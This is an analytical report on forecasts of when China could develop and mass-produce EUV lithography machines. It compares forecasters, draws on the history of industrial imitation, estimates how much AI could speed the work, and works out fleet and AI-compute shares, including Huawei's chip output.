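RAND's question was stricter about the machine's origin and speed. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines* (2024), the crowd gave a 45% chance of a Chinese machine capable of at least 90 wafers per hour before 2030. Based on the relation between power and speed that ASML measured in 2018, that speed requires about 160 W of source power. Harbin's source produces at most about 100 W. The question set no requirement for overlay, yield or the number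 of machines. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped write both questions, set a much more distant goal when she defined indigenisation for the initiative as domestic equipment able to meet all of China's needs for advanced AI chips.

### Who has an interest in the answer

ASML benefits when investors believe that China is far behind, because that lag protects its monopoly. Its shares fell by more than 8% at one point on the day The Information's report appeared. But ASML tells lawmakers that tighter controls would make China catch up sooner. Roger Dassen, its chief financial officer, made this argument in October 2026 about the MATCH Act, a proposed American law that would further restrict sales of DUV machines, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China.

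The company has long held this position. Fouquet's predecessor, Peter Wennink, said in 2024 that he had lobbied Western governments against tight restrictions (Fortune, 2024). Forecasting a long lag supports the company's message to investors but helps its lobbying less, since a ban that holds China back by 10 to 15 years sounds like a success. So Fouquet's figure is not simply lobbying, though he is not a neutral observer.

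Rohmund is in a similar position, because ASML owns part of his business and is its only customer for lithography optics. He told Bloomberg that extending the controls to more DUV machines would only speed up Chinese innovation.

Bank analysts write for clients who own or might buy ASML shares, and these clients lose money if a forecast is too early or too late. The UBS forecast relies on patents, which are a poor guide to whether a machine runs.

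Chinese officials have reason to set early dates, because these help to mobilise money and people, and their earlier dates have slipped badly. A government roadmap of September 2015 called for half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines to be domestic before 2020, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. SMEE's 90 nm machine had found hardly any buyers by then. Chinese companies' secrecy about their progress has the opposite effect, making volume production look further off than it is.

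Enthusiasts abroad and in the Chinese press have been even less reliable. AleksandarK repeated an unconfirmed March 2025 claim in *China Develops Domestic EUV Tool, ASML Monopoly in Trouble* that Huawei's EUV system would reach mass manufacturing in 2026. After Rohmund's interview, 快科技 quoted an unnamed industry veteran who called the foreign figures meaningless. It added, without giving an example, that technologies thought to be ten years away might arrive in two or three.

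The AI Futures Project and The Substrate sell no lithography machines. But a late date strengthens the case for export controls, which work only while China cannot make the machines itself, so readers who favour controls may accept the forecast too easily. Readers can check the forecast's arithmetic, which they cannot do for Fouquet's figure or Rohmund's.

### Where forecasters really disagree

The forecasts use different milestones, but they can be compared using ASML's record. The last column below assumes that the Shenzhen prototype in 2025 was at the stage ASML's had reached in 2006 or 2008, and adds the years ASML then took to reach each forecast's milestone.

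| Forecast for EUV | Milestone | Forecast date | Date at ASML's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 | 2027 |
| Patel, March 2026 | "Pre-commercial" machines | By 2030 | 2027–2029 |
| RAND crowd, late 2024 | Chinese machine at 90 wafers per hour | 45% before 2030 | 2034–2036 at the latest |
| Metaculus, September 2025 | A volume process with EUV in a Chinese fab | 90% before 2033 | 2036–2038 |
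| UBS, September 2026 | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV | After 2036 | 2036–2039 |
| Rohmund, September 2026 | A Chinese EUV machine | About 2041 | Depends on what "develop" means |
| AI Futures Project, June 2026 | Chips of 5 nm and below, at commercial scale | 2037–2044 | 2037–2039 |

For the government target, the column uses only the 2006 match, since a machine at ASML's 2008 stage would already have made test chips. For Patel, it uses ASML's 2010 pre-production machine. For the RAND question, it uses July 2017, when ASML reached 125 wafers per hour and so had passed 90.

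The government target and the forecasts by Patel, UBS and the AI Futures Project all fit ASML's pace. They are also compatible with each other, since China could make test chips in 2028, have a pre-production machine by 2030, and not reach volume production until the late 2030s.

Both crowd forecasts are hard to reconcile with ASML's pace. A Chinese machine at 90 wafers per hour before 2030 would require the Shenzhen programme to move about twice as fast as ASML did. A volume process before 2033 would require about 1.4 to 1.6 times ASML's pace, if the machines are Chinese. Part of the gap may come from the Metaculus wording, or from volunteers who counted a state-funded fab with very low yield as volume production. RAND's wording leaves less room for that explanation. Its crowd gave nearly even odds to an outcome that would come four or more years later at the base rate, so some of those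 volunteers must have expected a follower with a known target to take about half as long as the pioneer.

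## Comparisons of pioneers and followers

Forecasts based on ASML's record assume that a follower needs as long as the pioneer did. China might need less time, because it can copy a machine that already works, or more, because it lacks many of ASML's partners. The records of earlier followers give some idea of how large each effect can be.

### How much faster China would have to be

At ASML's pace, China would have needed another 12 to 14 years from 2025 to reach volume production with EUV. Dividing those years by China's speed relative to ASML's gives the time needed from 2025 at any other pace.

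| Speed relative to ASML | Years needed from 2025 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 12–14 | 2037–2039 |
| 1.4 times | 8.6–10 | 2034–2035 |
| Twice | 6–7 | 2031–2032 |
| 2.4 to 2.8 times | 5 | 2030 |
| Three times | 4–4.7 | 2029–2030 |

Each year that China moves no faster than ASML did increases the speed it needs to finish by 2030. If the Shenzhen programme made a year's progress at ASML's pace in 2026, although its prototype had exposed no wafer by the summer, it would have four years left to do work that took ASML 11 to 13 years. It would then need to move 2.8 to 3.3 times as fast as ASML did.

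A single factor also hides differences between stages. ASML took 11 years to get from its 2006 prototypes to a machine that could process 125 wafers per hour, and TSMC began making 5 nm chips in volume three years later. A follower can copy the machine, but its chipmakers still have to develop their own process. If that last stage takes three years again, a follower aiming for 2030 would have two years to do the work that took ASML 11. A government that accepts poor yields could shorten the last stage, but probably not eliminate it.

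### How long imitation usually takes

In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield describes a study of 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. He and his co-workers measured the time from the start of each imitator's applied research to the day its product went on sale. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and the original companies estimated the time and cost of copying the other 14. On average, imitation took 70% as long as the original innovation and cost 65% as much.

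An imitator that needs 0.70 of the pioneer's time, the average in the sample, is working about 1.4 times as fast, which would put Chinese EUV in 2034 or 2035. The ratio varied widely, however, and for about half of the products it was either below 0.40 or above 1.00. Volume production by 2030 requires a ratio of 0.36 to 0.42, so the quickest imitators in the sample were fast enough. Mansfield does not report how many there were, but if the outlying half divided evenly, about a quarter of the products had ratios below 0.40.

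The sample probably makes imitation look easier than it would be for a follower in EUV. It consists of recent products chosen more or less at random from large firms in the north-eastern United States, and few of these can have resembled an EUV machine, which has 100,000 components. The 34 actual cases also leave out anyone who tried to copy a product and failed.

For about a seventh of the products, copying cost at least as much as inventing. Mansfield found that this was often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that no patent disclosed. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of only about 7% in electronics and machinery. Scherer (2015) likewise concludes that the other advantages of being first usually protect an innovator better than patents do. He cites the airliner as a case where an imitator may need as much time and money as the pioneer. The airliner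 is probably a better comparison for a lithography machine than the average product is, since both machines combine parts from many specialised suppliers and have to run reliably for years.

### Battleships, stealth fighters and jet engines

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that copying has become harder as weapons have grown more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Every added component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of parts.

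In their account, complexity hinders an imitator in two ways. The imitator first has to build laboratories, test facilities and a workforce suited to the particular product, because general industrial strength no longer carries over. It also has to acquire tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience and cannot fully write down. In a modern weapons programme, thousands of engineers each hold a small part of that knowledge.

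Gilli and Gilli's two main cases are about a century apart. Britain commissioned the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, and Germany matched it within three to five years, although it had only slightly more than a decade of experience building warships. German industry could apply what it already knew about steel, chemicals and optics. China started work on its J-20 stealth fighter in the late 1990s and put it into service in 2017. That took about 20 years, as long as the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 still inferior. China had by then stolen some 50 terabytes of data, including designs for American stealth fighters, and had examined an American stealth aircraft that crashed in Serbia.

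China's difficulties with jet engines resemble ASML's with the EUV light source, since in both cases a working design did not last. At one point, Chinese engines for a copy of a Russian fighter reportedly needed an overhaul after every 30 hours of flight, compared with 400 hours for the Russian original. China spent about $22 billion developing its own fighter engine between 2010 and 2015 and was still struggling in 2019.

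The J-20 now flies mainly with Chinese WS-10 engines, and the fleet is growing quickly. Newdick (2026), in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, reports that the upgraded fighters that rehearsed for an air show in December 2026 lacked the more powerful WS-15, which reportedly flew on a prototype in 2023. It is unclear how many aircraft have it. So China took a long time to match the leader, but in the meantime it built many aircraft with a weaker engine. It could likewise begin volume production with a slow EUV machine while it develops a faster one.

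The comparison with weapons has limits. Gilli and Gilli ask when an imitator matches the leader's performance, whereas China needs only a machine that its fabs can use. Lithography also has a much larger published literature than stealth aircraft. The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) points out that China has far better access to foreign technology than the Soviet Union had, through supply chains and universities. But Gilli and Gilli chose China partly because of that access. If it made copying easy, the J-20 should have come sooner.

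### China's own record in lithography

China has already followed ASML once, with dry DUV machines. ASML sold its first 193 nm machine in 1998, 14 years after its founding. SMEE, founded in 2002, claimed to have a machine of this type in mass production in May 2025, 23 years after its founding. SMEE therefore took about 1.6 times as long as ASML, despite knowing that the method worked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SMEE because ASML had a head start from Philips. SMEE also had little chance to improve its machine in use, because Chinese fabs could buy better ones from abroad.

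China may have developed an EUV prototype faster than ASML did. ASML took nine years from starting its programme in 1997 to its 2006 prototypes. China had a prototype in 2025, ten years after the industrial plan that made EUV a national goal and four years after Huawei became seriously involved.

| Follower | Pioneer's time | Follower's time | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Mansfield's 48 products | 1 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
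| J-20 fighter, after the F-22 | About 20 years | About 20 years | About 1 |
| SMEE's dry 193 nm machine, after ASML's | 14 years | 23 years | 0.6 |
| China's EUV prototype, counted from 2015 | 9 years | 10 years | 0.9 |
| China's EUV prototype, counted from 2021 | 9 years | 4 years | 2.3 |

The last row comes close to the factor that a 2030 date requires, but it depends on two favourable assumptions. It ignores Chinese EUV work before 2021, and it treats the Shenzhen machine, which has only produced light, as equal to ASML's 2006 prototypes.

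American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) reports a more optimistic account, which it calls unverified. Some industry observers believe that a Chinese EUV prototype had been complete for almost two years by early 2026, and that the toolmaker SiCarrier had had it for a year and was building a production process around it. If they are right, the prototype dates from 2024, and volume production at ASML's pace would come a year earlier, between 2036 and 2038.

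None of these cases shows a follower bringing a machine this complex to volume production 2.4 times as fast as the pioneer. The closest support comes from Mansfield's quickest imitators, which copied much simpler products, and from a programme that has not yet printed a pattern.

### What China can copy, hire and take apart

A follower's most reliable advantage is knowing which approach works. China can skip xenon and the early laser designs that ASML and its suppliers worked on for years, because published papers describe much of what replaced them. Lin Nan's team in Shanghai has already reached a conversion efficiency of 3.42% in the laboratory, whereas ASML's development sources reached about 2.5% only around 2013, seven years after the company shipped its prototypes. ASML then needed about five more years to get 250 W sources running in customers' fabs.

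**Hiring.** People who worked on Shenzhen's prototype told Reuters that building it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees, the AI Futures Project notes. Similarly, Liang Mong Song joined the Chinese chipmaker SMIC after working at TSMC and Samsung, and he and the engineers he brought with him made it a global player. ASML limits which staff can work on EUV, but privacy laws restrict how far it can track people who leave.

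American Affairs argues that former ASML engineers matter most in making the machine's parts work together. They know how much error each part can contribute before overlay fails, which measurements reveal a drift, and how to correct it while the machine runs. This is the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, so hiring engineers is probably worth more than stealing documents. However, their knowledge loses value over time. ASML's production light sources have gone from 250 W to about 600 W since Lin left the company in 2021.

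**Espionage.** Hackers have broken into ASML several times, and ASML wrote in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent. A former employee also took trade secrets to China, although ASML said this was unlikely to matter much to its business. A follower may be unable to use what it steals. The Soviet Union obtained information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Similarly, even with the exact specifications of a ZEISS mirror, China could not make one if it had no way to polish it as accurately as ZEISS does.

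**Dismantled machines.** China has many ASML DUV machines that its engineers can take apart. A team of about 100 recent graduates is reverse-engineering lithography components, according to Reuters, and earns bonuses for putting them back together. American Affairs lists the parts of a DUV machine that would also help with EUV:

- equipment for handling wafers and masks
- precision stages and protection against vibration
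- temperature control
- software for calibration and for diagnosing faults

The optics and the light source are the least useful, because EUV needs different ones. According to American Affairs, the Shenzhen team probably did not salvage any parts specific to EUV, since China had no spare EUV machines to strip.

In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV machines had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ASML denied that any of its EUV machines were in China. Even a complete machine would not reveal how to make its parts. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material from its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the experts had left.

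### Money and guaranteed buyers

ASML's suppliers had to decide whether EUV would ever be profitable, and Nikon gave up on it because of the cost. The Chinese government wants its firms to build an EUV machine regardless of profit. The third phase of the state's chip investment fund, known as the Big Fund, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the whole industry and explicitly targets lithography. In late 2025 the state also launched a venture fund meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for semiconductors, AI and other advanced technology. It plans to invest over 15 to 20 years, so it does not depend on quick results.

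Money helps most by paying for several attempts at once. American Affairs describes at least three designs for a Chinese EUV light source: one that follows ASML's, one that uses fibre lasers, and one that heats tin with an electric discharge. About 30 organisations in Huawei's network are working on advanced lithography. ASML lost years on xenon, but if one of the Chinese designs fails, work on the others will already be under way.

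Parallel work also leaves fewer experienced people for each project, and Huawei has angered other Chinese chip companies by hiring away their engineers. The Big Fund has paid out its new money slowly since corruption scandals made officials cautious. A large budget does not remove the need for long testing, as China's $22 billion spending on jet engines shows.

Demand is the larger difference from ASML's case. ASML's first EUV customers bought tens of machines a year, mainly to make phone chips. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese firms could want more than 100 a year to make AI chips, which would give suppliers good reason to invest before the machine works.

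Demand from Chinese fabs has helped domestic suppliers of other chipmaking tools grow quickly. Their share of the fabs' equipment purchases rose from about 10% to 35% in three years, according to Tom's Hardware. In 2025 it passed 40% for etching and thin-film deposition tools and reached 25% for measurement tools. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, earned 27 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6 billion in all of 2020. Before the American export controls of October 2022, leading Chinese fabs were reluctant to use domestic tools. An industry insider told American Affairs that the change amounted to the "largest unforced technology transfer in history".

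These figures measure sales, so they do not show how long the tools took to develop or how well they work on the most advanced chips. Lithography had the lowest share of the four, at 18%, although its firms had the same government and customers after 2022 as the makers of etching tools. The difference suggests that a lack of demand was holding back etching and deposition, while lithography machines were not good enough.

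### Suppliers, fabs and the rest of the test line

ZEISS was a world leader in optics, and TRUMPF in lasers, before either worked on EUV. Many of China's component suppliers grew out of university projects and have sold little commercially. Nikon overtook GCA soon after it began making steppers, but it already made excellent lenses.

A machine is ready only when its slowest component is. If each of the 12 main groups of parts in a DUV machine had an independent 90% chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all 12 would be ready by then would be only 28%. The chance would be higher if components shared suppliers or staff, because they would be more likely to succeed or fail together. Imported parts can fill gaps in a prototype, but ASML's contracts bar its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else.

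Chinese fabs have also been poor partners for domestic toolmakers. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics rather than industrial engineers had tested the country's lithography machines, and that no chipmaker had dared to run one in a fab. By contrast, the TSMC manager responsible for EUV described his company and ASML as "one team". SMIC also has far less money and capacity to spend on experiments, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 compared with TSMC's $122 billion in 2025.

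SMIC's trial of an immersion machine shows that this reluctance is fading, because export controls leave Chinese fabs few alternatives for advanced production and none for EUV. The reluctance that held back SMEE for two decades is therefore a weak reason to expect the same delay now, although the fabs still lack experience.

Besides a lithography machine, a test line for 5 nm chips needs advanced tools for deposition, etching and measurement, which export controls already cover. Without good enough versions of these tools, engineers can't test how an EUV machine performs in a full process. Chinese toolmakers have made progress on all three, so this constraint is probably loosening.

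Masks may be a tighter constraint. Chipmakers pattern EUV masks with electron-beam writers, and the leading suppliers are IMS Nanofabrication, which Intel owns, and Japan's NuFlare. American Affairs found no public sign of a Chinese supplier with a comparable machine. China would have to rely on mask writers it has already imported, obtain more second-hand, or order masks abroad where export rules allow. It also needs nearly flawless mask blanks and better EUV resist. A good Chinese EUV machine could therefore stand partly idle while other suppliers catch up.

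### How much AI could help

China's lithography engineers can use AI systems that ASML did not have in the 2010s. These systems could affect each kind of work in a lithography programme differently.

| Kind of work | Examples | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Machine control, measurement, links to the fab's systems | Mostly the speed of writing and testing code |
| Simulation | Behaviour of the tin plasma; correcting mask patterns for distortion | Computing power, and data to check the model |
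| Analysis | Tracing a bad wafer to the machine, the etching or the resist | Number and quality of measurements |
| Physical work | Polishing mirrors, endurance tests, processing wafers | Time on equipment |

AI could help with the first three immediately. EUV machines run on millions of lines of code, and the AI Futures Project expects that coding agents (AI systems that write and test software on their own) could already make a meaningful difference. Better simulation could replace some experiments, and better analysis could extract more information from the rest. American Affairs also thinks that AI-based design tools could shorten parts of ASML's learning process, but sees no substitute for experience in a working fab.

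Physical work is harder to speed up. A wafer can take up to six months to go through a fab, so a team that has to see finished chips before designing its next experiment might complete only ten rounds in five years, although tests of a few layers are much quicker. Endurance tests are also hard to shorten. In 2018, the device that fires the tin droplets lasted about a month on average. To show that a new design lasts twice as long, engineers have to run it for about two months, even if a computer produced the design quickly.

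Simulation also misses some problems. Gilli and Gilli describe how computer models failed to predict a problem with the American F/A-18 fighter and gave little help in solving it, so the manufacturer had to do extensive ground and flight tests. Today's models are much better, but an immature EUV source has many interacting faults that engineers have not yet measured, and models can't include those that nobody has observed.

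Neither the AI Futures Project nor American Affairs cites a measurement of how much AI has shortened any part of a lithography programme. The AI Futures Project lists the size of the effect among its open questions. A simple formula can at least show how large it would have to be. If s is the share of the schedule that AI can speed up, and AI makes that share k times faster, then

overall speed factor = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

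| Share of the schedule AI speeds up | AI makes it 5 times faster | AI makes it instantaneous |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |
| 75% | 2.5 | 4 |

For AI alone to bring volume production forward to 2030, the work it speeds up would have to make up at least 58% to 64% of the schedule, even if that work then took no time. This is a share of the schedule, not of engineers' hours, because the date does not move if programmers finish sooner but still have to wait for a mirror.

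AI could add to a follower's ordinary advantages. If China would work at 1.4 times ASML's pace without AI, in line with Mansfield's average imitator, AI would have to make it another 1.7 to 2 times faster for China to reach volume production by 2030. Even if AI cut the time for the work it sped up to almost nothing, that work would have to make up at least 40% to 49% of the remaining schedule, and more if it still took some time. A programme held up mainly by software and analysis could meet that condition. But ASML spent most of its EUV years on source power, reliability, masks and resist, where progress depended heavily on physical trials.

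## Calculations of the output gap after an entrant's first machines

If China reached volume production with its own EUV machines in the late 2030s, it would start with a handful while ASML's customers ran more than a thousand. It would need more years to build a fleet large enough to matter. In the meantime, China can make AI chips on the immersion machines it has bought from ASML. Its output of those chips currently seems to depend less on the number of lithography machines than on yield and memory.

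### ASML's fleet

A rough comparison of the two fleets needs three numbers:

share = entrant's machines × relative productivity / ASML's fleet

Relative productivity is the number of working chips that one of the entrant's machines produces for each working chip from an ASML machine. A machine with 70% of ASML's speed and 80% of its availability, in a fab with 90% of the usual yield, produces about half as many working chips as an ASML machine.

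In spring 2026, 314 EUV machines were in use worldwide, and 26 more had gone out of service. TechSpot reports that these figures come from a document ASML circulated among officials in Washington to show that none of the machines were in China. ASML monitors its EUV machines remotely, so its count should be accurate.

| Year | EUV machines | Immersion DUV machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 131 |
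| 2026 (expected) | About 65 | About 130 |
| 2027 (planned) | About 85 | About 170 |
| 2028 (under study) | About 110 | About 220 |

The 2025 EUV figure comes from 快科技, which also reported that ASML's chief executive expected the company to deliver 80 or more EUV machines in 2027. The later rows use the capacity plans in ASML (2026), which start from 2026 and add 30% for 2027 and possibly another 30% for 2028. The EUV plans exclude High-NA machines.

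In October 2026 ASML said that even these increases would not fully meet demand (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The example below assumes a constant 80 machines a year, which may therefore be too low. But ASML has expanded slowly before, and it does not expect to pass its 2022 goal of about 60 EUV machines a year until 2026.

### A worked example

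Suppose ASML has 314 machines in use at the end of 2026 and adds 80 a year. A Chinese toolmaker starts volume deliveries in 2037, the earliest year China would reach that stage at ASML's pace. It delivers 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 machines in its first five years, each half as productive as ASML's.

| End of year | Entrant's machines | Equivalent in ASML machines | ASML's fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
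| 2037 | 5 | 2.5 | 1,194 | 0.2% |
| 2038 | 25 | 12.5 | 1,274 | 1% |
| 2039 | 65 | 32.5 | 1,354 | 2% |
| 2040 | 125 | 62.5 | 1,434 | 4% |
| 2041 | 205 | 102.5 | 1,514 | 7% |

If both companies then kept delivering 80 machines a year, the entrant's share would reach 16% at the end of 2046 and 25% around 2055.

The assumed build-up is already faster than ASML's. The entrant delivers its 100th machine in its fourth year, whereas ASML delivered its 100th more than seven years after its first production model.

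The example leaves out several details, most of which change the result by only a few percentage points:

- The count of 314 dates from spring 2026, so the fleet at the end of that year will probably be a few dozen machines larger. This barely changes the share.
- It takes more than a year after delivery for chips from a new production line to reach shops, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. If only machines delivered by the end of 2040 count, the share at the end of 2041 is 4%.
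- Old machines retire. If fabs scrapped each one after 15 years, all 314 of the original machines would be gone by the end of 2041, and the share would be 9%.
- ASML's customers also buy upgrades that make their existing machines faster. These raise the output of ASML's fleet without adding machines, so the example overstates the entrant's share.

### Earlier starts and faster build-ups

The next table gives the entrant's share at the end of 2041 under other assumptions. In the faster build-up, the entrant delivers 10, 40, 80, 120 and 160 machines in its first five years and 160 a year after that.

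| Assumptions | Equivalent in ASML machines | ASML's fleet | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 103 | 1,514 | 7% |
| Entrant's machines one eighth as productive | 26 | 1,514 | 2% |
| Entrant's machines as productive as ASML's | 205 | 1,514 | 14% |
| ASML adds 85 machines in 2027 and 110 a year from 2028 | 103 | 1,939 | 5% |
| Start in 2031, same build-up, then 80 a year | 343 | 1,514 | 23% |
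| Start in 2031, faster build-up | 685 | 1,514 | 45% |
| Start in 2031, faster build-up, and ASML adds 110 a year from 2028 | 685 | 1,939 | 35% |

Starting six years earlier more than triples the share, while doubling the machines' productivity only doubles it. The start date is also the most uncertain input. To reach volume production in 2031, China would have to develop EUV about twice as fast as ASML did.

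Even with a 2031 start, the entrant would need several years to become a large producer. Its share at the end of 2035 would be 10% with the original build-up and 20% with the faster one. The faster build-up requires building 160 machines a year by 2035, about two and a half times what ASML expects to build in 2026.

### From machines to AI computing power

A country's share of the world's EUV machines can differ from its share of AI chips, because fabs also use EUV for phone processors, memory and other products. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, offers a way to convert between the two. It assumes about 700 EUV machines by 2031, close to the 714 in the example above. In theory, these could make enough chips from 2026 onwards for 780 to 870 gigawatts (GW) of AI data centres, measured by the electricity the chips use. If only half of EUV capacity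 went to AI chips, the figure would be 390 to 430 GW.

The theoretical output averages roughly 0.3 GW a year per machine across the example's fleet over those six years. At that rate, the entrant's 103 equivalent machines could support about 30 GW of new AI chips a year if they made nothing else. The world's AI data centres had about that much capacity in total at the start of 2026.

A 7% share could therefore still be a large amount of computing power. If a government also reserved its machines for AI chips while ASML's customers used half of theirs for other products, the government's share of AI chip output would rise to about 14%.

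But the estimate of 0.3 GW assumes that the rest of the supply chain keeps up. A gigawatt of less efficient chips also does less computing. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips in 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a chip three years behind the best is about a quarter as fast. Some of the gain came from better chip designs and larger chips, which an entrant could copy without better lithography.

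Fast growth in the world's computing power also widens the output gap that a delay causes. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the amount of new AI computing capacity sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is about 2.5-fold growth a year. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. At 2.5-fold annual growth, a producer two years behind the leader adds only 16% as much capacity as the leader does.

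That growth is unlikely to last. Europe 2031 forecasts that annual growth in the world's AI computing power will fall from about 2.2-fold now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of limits on EUV. If growth in sales of new capacity slowed to the same rate, a producer two years behind would add 64% as much capacity as the leader. A shortage of ASML machines would therefore make it easier for an entrant to catch up.

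### The immersion machines China already owns

China's chipmakers have received about 343 immersion machines since 2012, according to a count by the Centre for Technology & Statecraft reported in WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026). About 300 of them are models that can be used for 7 nm chips:

| ASML model | Machines delivered to China |
|---|---|
| NXT:1980i | 270 |
| NXT:2000i | 6 |
| NXT:2050i | 22 |

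Chinese companies bought around 90 of the NXT:1980i machines in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. This count comes from the centre, which wants a complete ban on selling immersion machines to China, and outsiders cannot check it against ASML's published accounts. It is unclear how many of the machines still run.

The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future* puts China's share of ASML's immersion sales in 2024 at more than half. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) estimates that China bought about 90 immersion machines that year, by multiplying ASML's 129 shipments by a Chinese share of 70%.

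The institute, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, calculates what these machines could produce. Most can process 275 to 330 wafers per hour. A machine running nonstop at 275 would make about 2.4 million wafer passes a year. The institute concludes that the roughly 90 machines bought in 2024 could sustain production of several million 7 nm wafers.

This is close to a maximum. ASML's figure for a 7 nm chip made with DUV is 34 passes per wafer. With that many passes, 90 machines running nonstop could process 6.4 million wafers a year. The institute counts more than 80 lithography steps for a 7 nm chip and says chipmakers have to repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. With 80 steps, 12 of them printed four times, a wafer needs 116 passes, and the same machines could process 1.9 million wafers a year. The two counts probably differ because the higher one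 includes undemanding layers that a fab can print on older machines.

The institute estimates that multipatterning takes Chinese fabs one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs with EUV. SMIC's 5 nm process reportedly costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has yields as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working SMIC chip costs about six times as much as TSMC's at that yield.

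A state could decide to accept slower production and lower yields. According to a report summarised by TrendForce, multipatterning at scale could still narrow China's gap in computing power. The resulting chips would use more electricity, but China is adding energy capacity roughly ten times as fast as the United States.

Domestic immersion machines would add little at first. The roughly 20 that China plans to build in 2027 would increase its stock of about 300 capable machines by only 7%, even if they worked as well as ASML's. They would matter more as replacements if China lost access to ASML's spare parts and engineers.

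### Huawei's output

Huawei designs China's best-known AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC makes most of the advanced chips that Huawei can no longer buy from TSMC. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024 (Blablová and Rahman, 2025, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*). About a million Nvidia chips legally reached China that year. Huawei's target for 2025 was 400,000, but the American Enterprise Institute cites reported shipments of 800,000.

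Most of the 2025 chips contained dies (pieces of silicon) that TSMC had made before American sanctions stopped the supply. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than two million Ascend dies to companies acting for Huawei. The rise in shipments is therefore weak evidence of how fast SMIC's production grew.

Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million dies, and it now has to rely more on SMIC to make them. That would be enough for 800,000 Ascend 910C chips, which were introduced in 2024 and use two dies each. If most of the 2025 chips were also 910Cs, reaching the target would keep shipments level while replacing TSMC's dies with SMIC's, which would still be a large increase in domestic production.

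The target would take the time of only one to four lithography machines, out of about 300. A wafer has room for a little over 100 dies of 6.5 cm², ignoring waste at the edge, and about 40 of them would work at the 40% yield reported in early 2025. Huawei would therefore need 40,000 wafers a year, which would take 1.4 million passes at 34 per wafer or 4.6 million at 116. A machine running at half its theoretical maximum would make 1.2 million passes a year.

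A real fab would need more than that, because it assigns machines to particular layers and keeps some in reserve. SMIC also uses its 7 nm lines for phone chips, and many of China's immersion machines make memory or older kinds of chip. But even if only 4% of the dies worked, the target would require at most about 40 machines. The supply of new immersion machines would limit Huawei's output only if the company wanted many times more chips, or if other chipmakers refused to give up machines.

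### How large the American lead is

Estimates of Chinese and American computing power differ widely, partly because they count different things.

| Estimate | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS projection for the end of 2025 | Number of AI chips | 14.3 million in the United States, 4.6 million in China |
| Europe 2031 | China's share of world AI computing power, in gigawatts | About 11% |
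| Europe 2031 | China's share, adjusted for chip performance | About 5% |
| American Enterprise Institute | Chinese production, against that of the US-led chip industry | 1% to 2% |

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected a Chinese total of 4.6 million chips, which was probably too high. The total included 1.9 million AI chips that Huawei was expected to make in 2024 and 2025, but the reported figures add up to about one million. Another 1.9 million were Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, but the American government blocked sales of the main model for part of 2025. The paper also counted each chip once regardless of its speed, which makes China's position look stronger than it is.

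Europe 2031 uses Epoch AI's data to estimate China's current share of the world's AI computing power. Adjusted for chip performance, that share is about 5%. China's share of the electricity used by AI chips is larger, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, but the performance-adjusted figure is the better guide to how much AI China can train and run. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, about 14 times China's share.

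The 1% to 2% estimate is lower because it covers what China makes, while the 5% includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own. If imports stopped, China's share of the total would gradually approach its share of production.

An Ascend 910C has 76% of the speed of Nvidia's 2022 H100 on paper, and about 60% in tests by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Huawei's 2026 target of 800,000 910Cs would therefore equal roughly 480,000 to 610,000 H100s. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips (TPUs), shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Huawei's target for the whole year would match three to four weeks of those shipments.

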